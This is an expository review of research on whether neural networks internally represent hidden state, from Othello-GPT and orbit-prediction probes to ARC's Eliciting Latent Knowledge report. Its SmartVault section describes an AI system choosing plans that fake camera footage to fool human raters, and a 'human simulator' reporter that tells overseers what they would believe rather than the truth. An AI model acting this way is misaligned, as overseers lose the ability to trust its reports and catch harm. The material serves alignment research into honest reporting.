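Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to natural language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. At each word or word fragment, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. The text looked ordinary. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on this text alone. A linear probe on the new model's activations predicted the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and picked the right direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing and 76 per cent for an ideal observer with full access to the writing model.

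Jerpelea also trained a control network on text in which the direction could switch to any of the other seven, and it still reached an R² of 0.41 on the original documents. Most of the original network's score therefore comes from recognising the current direction by its effect on recent words. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to knowledge of the ring. The two networks scored the same on text before the first switch, where knowing the ring doesn't help, which supports this explanation.

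Existing language models are harder to study because nobody knows their ideal beliefs. One solution is to give them data from a known source. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) did this with series of random numbers and reports that the models' estimates of the numbers' distribution lie on curved surfaces in the activations. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used stories instead. After each sentence, they asked a model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes could predict these ratings from activations recorded while the model read the story without the question, and changing the activations changed the ratings. Because the labels were the model's own answers, the experiment shows that its activations and answers agree but cannot show that either is correct.

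*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) describes a search for belief states without labels. The method looks for groups of features whose combined activity fills a triangle or a similar shape, as beliefs about a few states would. On a small transformer trained on five known processes, it found all five. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, it found 13 candidates. For five of them, position within the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did on at least some of the text. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Only one of the five also scored high when Levinson tried to use it to steer the model's writing. That candidate seems to represent whether a text is in the first, second or third person, which is visible in the text itself. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

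### Facts without observable consequences

Levinson's search is an exception. Shai and colleagues could fit their regression only because they had designed the process and could calculate the right belief for every sequence. The regression translates the transformer's activations into beliefs, and they trained it on the beliefs they had calculated.

A more basic limit is that the predictor may not represent the distinction we want to translate. Infinitely many hidden processes can produce exactly the same sequences, and in theory, an ideal predictor needs to distinguish only pasts that lead to different futures. This is why the factory's predictor could merge two kinds of damage.

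Whether a hidden fact is useful for prediction depends on what the model is trained to predict. If sunshine faded the paint on the weather station but did not affect temperature, tracking sunshine would not help a network predict temperatures, but it would help a network that also had to predict photographs of the station. Training on more kinds of observation therefore makes more facts useful for a model to represent, though some facts may not affect any of the data.

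### Theorems about capable agents

Several theorems extend the question of what prediction requires to agents, which choose actions to reach goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent are enough to recover a world model, meaning a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

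Suppose an action in a given state leads to a particular result with probability 0.3. The experimenter asks the agent to make the result occur either at most k times in the next ten attempts or more than k times, and the agent commits to one of these goals with its first move. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. For k = 2 that is "more than 2", with a probability of 0.62, and for k = 3 it is "at most 3", with a probability of 0.65. The experimenter can infer from where the agent switches that the probability of the result is about 3 in 10.

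In general, if P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is its failure rate, meaning that it reaches every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.065. Raising δ to 0.5 increases this bound only to 0.09, so an agent that often fails at long tasks must still have learned a good deal about its environment.

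The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, whose probabilities do not change over time. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't act at random. The result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because they can behave optimally without revealing anything about the probabilities. An earlier paper by Richens and Everitt, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), considers agents that must cope with changes to the environment instead of new goals. It proves that an agent that does well under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. This conclusion is stronger, since a model that only predicts the next state may not determine which of two simultaneous variables affects the other.

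Richens and colleagues suggest that their method could help people supervise agents that know more than they do. It needs only the agent's choices, so nobody has to interpret activations. But an agent that sees the full state has no latent facts to infer, and the researchers acknowledge it is unclear what an agent with a partial view would have to learn.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and may act at random. The conclusion holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states themselves and the theorem assumes that the agent is good at reaching them. Confirming that assumption by experiment would require observing the hidden states. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to observations, even an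 optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that if an agent does well on average at betting on future observations, its memory must distinguish between histories with clearly different futures. Such a memory is close to a belief state, but it does not amount to knowledge of the hidden mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same observations and the agent need not remember distinctions that none of its bets depend on.

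## Othello boards and planetary orbits: hidden state found and not found

Shai and colleagues designed the process themselves. Researchers studying a process they didn't design usually guess what the hidden state is and then look for it. In the board game Othello, they guessed that a network would track the discs on the board, and they found that it did. In planetary motion, they looked for the force of gravity. The network predicted the planets' motion very well, but researchers disagree about whether it represented the force only roughly or not at all.

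### A network trained on lists of moves

Two people play Othello on a board of 64 squares, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre. A player must place each new disc so that it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs, so a disc can change colour many times during a game.

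Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move. The training data listed only the squares on which the players had placed their discs, such as C5, with no board, rules or colours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The experimenters can reconstruct the hidden board from the moves with a simple program and use it to check their probes.

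After the network was trained on random games, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Li and colleagues tested whether it had memorised games by removing every game that opened at C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and training it again. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent they got wrong on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer.

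*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board from a record of the moves. The control experiment counts against this. The untrained network's activations also carry some information about the moves, but the same kind of probe got about 25 per cent of squares wrong on that network. The best evidence that the trained network represents the board came from editing that representation.

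For example, in a position with a white disc on E6, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the adjustment at several successive layers, because later layers also draw on information that the first edit has not changed. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal prediction as an error. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

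The method reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06 even for boards that no legal game can produce. The network cannot have seen any moves that follow such a board, so it must have worked out the legal moves from the board it represented. This shows that the network meets the causal half of ARC's condition on a model's internals, which a probe alone cannot show.

### Mine or yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board is essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes work very well on the same network if they classify each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent).

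| Labels for each square | Kind of probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The reason is a matter of simple algebra. Let s be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is then

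c = s × t

A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of s and t, but not their product. If it gives "mine" a positive weight for black, it will be right on Black's turns and wrong on White's. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, so it recovers the colours from the same activations.

The new labels also made editing easier. Instead of using gradient descent, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors.

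Representing discs as mine or yours makes sense in hindsight, because the rules are the same for both players and the network can use one procedure to find the legal moves on every turn. But people see black and white discs, and Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Anyone who had tried only linear probes for colours might have concluded that the network did not represent the board. This is a very mild ontology mismatch, since one multiplication translates between the two descriptions.

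They add an example from physics. Suppose a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and one of its units holds the square of their distance. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity that appears in Newton's law. Which description seems natural depends on the observer.

### How much of the board the network tracks

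Part of a probe's accuracy may come from information that is easy to get without tracking the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well one can predict an Othello board without ever working out a flip, using facts such as which player placed a disc on a square and how many moves ago. This gave an accuracy of about 80 per cent, which Garg calls the floor. The moves fully determine the board, so the best possible score is 100 per cent, and a probe's useful contribution is

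(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

Garg's nonlinear probe for colours scored 0.89, which covers 0.09 of the available 0.20, or 45 per cent of the range. The linear probe for colours scored about 0.75, which is below the floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.99 and covered 92 per cent of the range. Garg trained these probes on fewer positions than the original researchers did, so the figures are probably a little low.

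The finding does not require a network as large as the original. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a single-layer Othello-GPT.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network's method as updating the board and then using it to find the legal moves, but this description is incomplete late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the board first became fully correct with the layer at which the legal moves did. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the legal moves sometimes became correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. By then there are few empty squares and many of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still worked at this stage, with 0.11 errors instead of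 1.99, so the network apparently uses the board as well.

The network is also less reliable near the end of the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) adds up the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves. The total rises during the game and reaches about 7 per cent at move 58, even though the network's first choice is almost always legal.

The championship version tracks the board less well. Its top-ranked move was illegal about 5 per cent of the time, and the best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4 per cent of squares. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Vafa and others, in which a network trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Strong players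 reach only a small share of all possible positions, and for those the network may be able to predict well enough from familiar sequences of moves.

### An accurate predictor of orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the kind Flint had imagined and tested his assumption that it would discover Newton's laws.

A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. The training data gave positions at regular intervals, with each coordinate divided into 7,000 bins and each bin treated as a word, so that the model could learn the orbits as if they were text. Its predictions for new solar systems were excellent (R² above 0.9999). Its squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the previous position.

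This accuracy does not require Newton's laws. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, and a planet's ellipse and timing are enough to predict where it will be. The question is therefore whether the network uses something like Newton's variables or a different summary of the orbit.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues did not look for these variables in the activations. They examined how the network extrapolates when it learns a new task from a few examples, which is known as its inductive bias. Their test, the inductive bias probe, has four steps:

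1. The researchers specify the hidden state they have in mind. For Othello, this is the board. For orbits, it consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They invent a task whose answers depend only on that state. For Othello, they assign a 0 or a 1 to each board at random.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of the task.
4. They record the copy's answers to new inputs, then start again with another task, 100 times in all.

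Suppose two different orders of moves lead to the same board, and the examples include only one of them. A network that extrapolates according to the board should give both the same answer. It should also give different boards different answers in many of the tasks. Vafa and colleagues measure these two properties separately:

respecting the state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing the state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

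They rescale both scores so that 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 means perfect. Both scores are necessary because a network that always outputs 1 treats equal states identically but can't distinguish different ones. The test's advantage over ordinary probes is that it depends only on whether two states are equal, so it doesn't matter whether a network represents discs as black and white or as mine and yours.

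In the orbital tasks the answers were numbers, so the researchers compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as input. The network did poorly, giving similar answers for orbits in very different states. Its answers also differed between orbits whose states were very similar.

### A nonsensical law of gravitation

A second test used the force itself. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

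F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system's orbits. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions for other systems. On one sample the best formula was

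F ∝ (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂)

The other four samples each produced a different formula, and three of these did not contain the distance. The oracle, which estimated each force from the two most similar states in the training data, led to Newton's formula on all five samples. The examples therefore contained enough information for a model with the right variables.

The comparison was arguably unfair because the oracle was given the planet's mass, which appears in Newton's formula. Positions reveal almost nothing about that mass, since a light planet and a somewhat heavier one follow practically the same orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two force values from every test orbit in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements around their common centre do reveal the masses, and again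 got a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁ / exp(r).

A smaller test covered three leading language models of the time, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the 450 positions of an orbit and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the answers were poor. Such models can easily recite Newton's law, so here they failed to apply a law they could state, which is the reverse of latent knowledge.

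### The same test on Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested five types of network trained on Othello. The networks' first choice of move was legal at least 99 per cent of the time, but their scores on the inductive bias probe were mediocre. The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards.

The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing two boards was 0.63 when their legal moves differed, but only 0.46 when the moves were the same. The researchers also fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. It often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The researchers conclude that a network often recovers "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

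This is compatible with the near-perfect linear probes because the two methods measure different things. A linear probe learns from many labelled boards which directions in the activations matter, and ignores the rest. Fine-tuning on 100 examples gives the network little information about what matters, so its answers depend on whichever features it uses most readily. The activations can contain the whole board even if the network tends to extrapolate from the legal moves.

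These scores are limited evidence of what a model knows, because a model can score high without knowing the board. A transformer with no training on Othello, fine-tuned on the same small tasks, scored 0.71 and 0.84, at least as well as the trained one on both measures. But training on Othello moves clearly helped on larger tasks that depend on the board. When the task was to say whether black or white discs were in the majority, the trained transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 per cent.

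### Kepler's model and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue that the transformer failed on orbits because it lacked three inductive biases. These are fairly general assumptions about space and time, and do not include the law of gravitation.

The first is spatial smoothness. When each bin is a separate word, the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined the vectors that represent the bins in Vafa and colleagues' published network. The best linear map from these vectors to the real coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit plotted from the vectors became four fuzzy clouds. Without a planet's exact position, the network cannot calculate its distance from the sun, let alone the force.

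In small experiments with sine waves, they found that the error of this map follows

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires more than twice as much data to keep the map equally good. The simplest solution is to use no bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

That creates a problem with stability, the second bias. When a network predicts a long path one step at a time, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions during training so that the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that used coordinates beat those that used bins, whatever the amount of data.

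The predictions were now better, but the network still had no precise representation of force. Only the third bias, temporal locality, changed this. In Newtonian mechanics, if the time steps are short, the next position depends on just the current position and the one before:

r_next ≈ 2 r_now − r_before − (GM × r_now / |r_now|³) × Δt²

Here r is the position relative to the sun, M the sun's mass and Δt the length of a step. For example, suppose GM is 1, Δt is 0.2, and a planet on a circular orbit has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). The first two terms continue this movement in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The last term, the pull of gravity, brings the planet back to (0.980, 0.199), which is on the circle.

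Liu and colleagues imposed locality by limiting the network's input to the last two positions. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the quantities that describe an ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes.

| Positions in the input | R² for force | R² for the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

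With a long input, the network apparently fits an ellipse to the earlier positions and continues it, as Kepler did. It computes the force when the input is short. The network that fits an ellipse predicts better because having many positions helps average out the noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the network with the less precise representation of force.

These results warrant some caution, partly because the simulated orbits were simpler than those of Vafa and colleagues, with one planet, a sun of constant mass and one length of time step. The values of about 0.9 are hard to interpret without a floor like Garg's, since the force depends on the planet's position, which the network receives as input. The evidence also comes only from probing the activations, not from editing them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher has to know what to look for, and they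 found the ellipses because they already knew Kepler's laws.

### When the test changes the model

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection to the 2025 experiments. Fine-tuning changes the network, so it may destroy the knowledge the researchers want to measure.

They repeated the orbital experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared several ways of estimating the force on unfamiliar orbits. Estimates from a linear probe on the unchanged network's activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw coordinates, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from the network's computation. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. Symbolic regression on the first probe's estimates found a 1/r² term, plus a remainder that depended on the distance and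 the star's mass.

Internò and colleagues also examined how fine-tuning had changed the network. The activations in the deeper layers no longer resembled the original ones, and the planet's speed and distance from the star had become harder to read from them. The researchers attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of our sun, whereas the original training data covered a wide range of stellar masses. They argue that with so little variety, the network could reduce its error by a shortcut and lose the variables it needed elsewhere.

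Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. In a simulated supernova, none of the networks had learned to predict the explosion well, and linear probes for its energy reached a correlation of at most about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, and the gain must have come from the fine-tuning.

The objection is strong against the test on our own solar system, where the sun's mass never varies. It is weaker against the formulas from the simulated systems, because Vafa and colleagues gave those stars masses between 0.5 and 5 times that of the sun. The two groups also set different standards. Internò and colleagues show that somebody with enough labelled forces can read a good estimate from the network. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network would itself rely on Newton's variables in a new task, and it didn't.

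The measurements agree more closely than the conclusions do. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, close to the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found for networks with a long input. In both cases the activations contain a fair approximation of the force, not the exact law. We would expect this even from a network that never uses the force, if it represents distance for some other purpose. The poor map of the bins does not rule out such a representation, because later layers can correct the map. Internò and colleagues found the force easiest to read in the tenth of the network's twelve layers.

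An editing experiment like those on Othello-GPT could help settle whether the network uses the force to predict the orbit. If it does, editing its activations to represent a stronger force should make the predicted path curve more sharply. If the path does not change, the information about the force in the activations is at most a by-product. A direct translator could then give only a rough answer to a question about the force, and an error in that answer would not mean that the network contained a more accurate one.

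## The SmartVault: two reporters that agree on every training question

With the orbits, it was unclear whether the network represented the hidden quantity at all. The main thought experiment in ARC's 2021 report assumes that the predictor represents the hidden fact. The question is whether training can produce a reporter that states it. Christiano and colleagues argue that improving the answers used in training cannot guarantee this on its own. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved a formal version of part of the argument.

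### A plan that fakes the footage

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and a vast number of actuators, which are devices that move or switch something. Its owner can watch the footage but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI system does it. The system has three parts:

1. A predictor receives the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out.
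2. A second model learns from people's ratings of predicted footage and estimates how good an outcome would look to them.
3. A search program tries many sequences and picks the one with the best estimated rating.

People have to judge only the resulting footage, so the vault can use sequences far too complicated for anyone to follow. But one sequence might trap the robber, while another might let him leave with the diamond and feed the camera a recording of the untouched room. Both produce good footage, so the search doesn't favor the first. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten post about the ARC report, describes a low-tech version in which a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. Even a system that could easily have stopped the thief may end up helping him, because the ratings depend on the picture.

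Christiano and colleagues favour adding more cameras but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough search could find a plan that fools every camera at once. The owner would be in an arms race with their own security system. A human inspector is in effect one more sensor, and a plan might incapacitate the inspector and forge the report.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests questioning the predictor instead, since it must account for the faking to predict the footage correctly. If the answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" were an honest "no", the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the trick works. To get such answers, the paper proposes attaching a reporter to the part of the predictor that works out what is happening, before the part that turns this into video.

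### How a Bayes net answers a question

To say exactly what the reporter should do, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people who train it both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow means that the second variable depends on the first. A very small net for the vault could have three variables: whether the diamond is in the room at the end (D), whether the camera's picture is fake (C), and whether the footage shows a diamond (F). Arrows run from D and C to F, and the probability of any combination of values is

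P(D, C, F) = P(D) × P(C) × P(F | D, C)

The footage shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if the picture is fake, so the last factor is always 1 or 0.

Suppose the owner thinks the diamond has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a robbery and puts the chance of a fake picture at 1 per cent. The search proposes a strange plan. The predictor, using its knowledge of the electronics, gives this plan a 98 per cent chance of corrupting the camera and only a 2 per cent chance of saving the diamond.

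| Diamond | Picture | Footage shows | Owner's probability | Predictor's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the room | Real | Diamond | 0.495 | 0.0004 |
| In the room | Fake | Diamond | 0.005 | 0.0196 |
| Gone | Fake | Diamond | 0.005 | 0.9604 |
| Gone | Real | Empty pedestal | 0.495 | 0.0196 |

Drawing conclusions from an observation is called inference. It works by crossing out the combinations that contradict the observation and rescaling the rest so that they add up to 1. If the footage shows a diamond, the owner crosses out the last row. The remaining rows add up to 0.505, of which 0.5 belongs to cases where the diamond is in the room, so the owner concludes that there is a 99 per cent probability that it is there. The same calculation with the predictor's numbers gives 2 per cent. A realistic net has far too many combinations to list, so it would need an approximate method.

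Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are messier than Bayes nets. They use Bayes nets as a test case, reasoning that a training method that fails on such an orderly predictor is unlikely to be reliable on a messier one.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

The predictor's net need not contain a variable for "the diamond is in the room". In one of the report's examples, it has a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. The owner's variable is then a simple function of the predictor's variables, because one can go through the points inside the vault and check whether any of them contains the diamond. The direct translator applies a function of this kind for each human variable and then reads off the answer:

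answer = Q(f(z))

Here z is the predictor's internal state after inference, f stands for the functions that convert the predictor's variables into human ones, and Q selects what the question asks for.

The human simulator takes only the footage v and the actions a from the predictor. It then works out what a person would infer from them:

answer = Q(H(v, a))

H is inference in the human net. For the strange plan, the direct translator gives a 2 per cent probability that the diamond is in the room, and the human simulator gives 99 per cent. For an ordinary plan, where the predictor's probabilities match the owner's, both give 99 per cent.

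The report also describes both reporters for Conway's Game of Life, where the correct translation is known exactly. The game is a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. People in this example see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They infer objects from changes in these totals, such as an object of size five that moves diagonally. The predictor assigns probabilities to complete histories of the grid. To answer whether an object is at a certain place, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all histories in which the cells there form the right pattern. The human simulator converts each history into block totals, works out what people would infer from them, and averages the results. If some other arrangement of cells produced the same totals as the object, only the direct translator would distinguish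 the two.

In the baseline training scheme, a weak AI system operates the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens and label the footage correctly. The system may try to tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways. The first three cases below could occur in this training set:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond in the room? | Human simulator |
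|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond | The theft, then an empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes the diamond, then tapes a photo of it over the lens | The theft, the tape, then a diamond | No | No |
| The vault's own plan loses the diamond and fakes the footage undetectably | Diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes |

The two reporters have the same loss on the first three cases, so the labels don't push gradient descent towards either one. Their answers would differ in the fourth case, but nobody can label it correctly from the footage. If training produces the human simulator, the search will again favour plans that fool people, and the reporter will wrongly indicate that those plans worked.

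### When the labels contain mistakes

The two reporters tie only if the labels are perfect. Suppose a thief appears in a hundred of a million training videos and tapes a photo over the lens so neatly that the labellers miss it. The direct translator loses points for giving the true answer in those hundred cases, while the human simulator repeats the labellers' mistake and gets a perfect score. As Astral Codex Ten points out, only the human simulator's rule, "say what the questioner thinks is true", then fits all the data.

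In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the damage:

- Developers could penalise an answer only if a person is confident that some other answer is clearly better. Arbitrary choices of wording or emphasis in the labels would then no longer give the human simulator an advantage.
- An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong. If this made people doubt a label, they could leave it out.
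- If a few examples have an unusually large effect on what the reporter learns, developers could find them and either discard them or check them with much more care.
- A reporter that needs fewer examples leaves less room for error. With 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would probably mean no errors at all, whereas a billion examples would require a rate of about one in a billion.

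"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" then sets the problem of errors aside. Even with perfect labels, both reporters would fit the training data equally well, so developers need some further reason for training to arrive at the direct translator. If they found one, it would probably also outweigh a few labeling mistakes. This is a sensible order of work, though it leaves open how many mistakes a given method could tolerate.

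### Three ways to get better answers

The obvious remedy is to add training cases in which the footage fools an observer but the developers know the truth by other means. Christiano and colleagues examine three versions of this idea in a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker looks for a possible situation in which the method would produce a reporter that gives plainly wrong answers even though the predictor "knows" better. A single coherent case defeats the proposal, even if it is improbable. The researchers chose this strict standard because they fear that methods that work on today's systems could fail quickly and without warning once AI systems can outsmart people. The game can therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice.

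The first proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the footage. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator considers flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the picture is real. The operator labels it fake. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, and the direct translator gets it right.

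But a reporter could also imitate a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws. Its answers would match the operator's labels whenever the predictor had detected the trick, so the new data would not distinguish it from the direct translator. Because it would still reason only with human knowledge, it would report that all was well if the vault's AI later found an attack based on a property of transistors that no human understands. A human operator could have supplied a training example of such an attack only by accident, and would have mislabeled it, as the observer would.

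The second proposal is to have AI assistants expand human knowledge by designing experiments, finding arguments and explaining the results. Researchers have suggested ways to keep such assistants honest, for example by having AI systems debate each other or by dividing a hard task into parts small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work. The operator could then use and correctly label attacks that no unaided person would have understood.

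Their counterexample is that, with limited computation, the predictor could know things that even well-assisted people do not. Gradient descent produced the predictor's knowledge, while the assistants have to produce knowledge that people can follow step by step, and the two processes may not learn the same things from the same amount of computation. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation to train than a system that could explain why each protein folds as it does. A reporter that imitates the best-informed people possible with limited computation would again match every label and miss some attacks.

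This objection depends on the requirement that an honest system cost only slightly more than an ordinary one. The requirement exists because somebody would probably build the ordinary system if the honest one cost much more. Christiano and colleagues accept that people could eventually understand what the predictor knows, and they leave open that somebody might show that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can. They claim only that a gap between the two is plausible.

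The third proposal tries to close this gap by applying gradient descent to human beliefs. The method, which they call imitative generalisation, has three steps:

1. Define a large set of possible changes to people's model of the world.
2. Train a model to predict what forecasts people would make if they adopted a given change.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible.

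In the ideal case, people end up with a model of the world as good as the predictor's. They learn how transistors behave, still know what a diamond is, and can label even the most sophisticated attacks. But the search selects mainly for good forecasts of footage, and the best forecasting model may have no variables for diamonds or robbers. It may even include the word "diamond" but use it to refer to something else, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopted this model could forecast the footage very well but would not know how to use the model to tell whether the diamond was safe.

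### Ontology mismatch

An ontology here is the set of variables used to describe the world. The mismatch between two ontologies can be small or large. Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" differ from black and white by one multiplication. In the vault, the predictor might represent the world as atoms, and "diamond" would then be a pattern of carbon atoms that takes some effort to specify. Christiano and colleagues consider such neat cases useful for building examples but unlikely in practice. They also imagine an AI system that forecasts what people will do from large-scale social regularities, without representing what any individual believes or wants.

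They worry most about models whose variables differ from ours in some way other than level of detail, and which people may not even recognise as concepts. They wrote in 2021 that a language model contains some structures that researchers can recognise and many that they can't. The model might turn out to use mostly human concepts, or some of its computation might have no short explanation.

The owner's questions can still have clear answers despite a mismatch. An AI system that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields may have no variable for a chair that persists through time. But if somebody secretly swaps the chair for a replica, it is clearly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Other questions have no clear answer because the human concept is too poor. People who believed that miasma, or bad air, caused the flu could ask whether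 there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill. "Yes" might be the most useful answer if the guests had infected one another, and "no" if somebody had poisoned them. ARC requires correct answers only to questions whose answers would be obvious to somebody who understood the situation.

Under the third proposal, people would have the better model and could study how it produces its forecasts. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the source code of a simulation of our own universe. Civilisation might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code, but perhaps only a few years to find out which parts correspond to tables and people, and the right correspondence might then seem obvious. Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with this hope, because they want a procedure for recognising the right correspondence in any model. Without one, a search for a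 reporter that agrees with people's labels may again find the human simulator.

They were very uncertain how much of the remaining difficulty this accounts for, and said it could be 50 per cent or 5 per cent. Christiano thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that ELK has a solution for the worst case.

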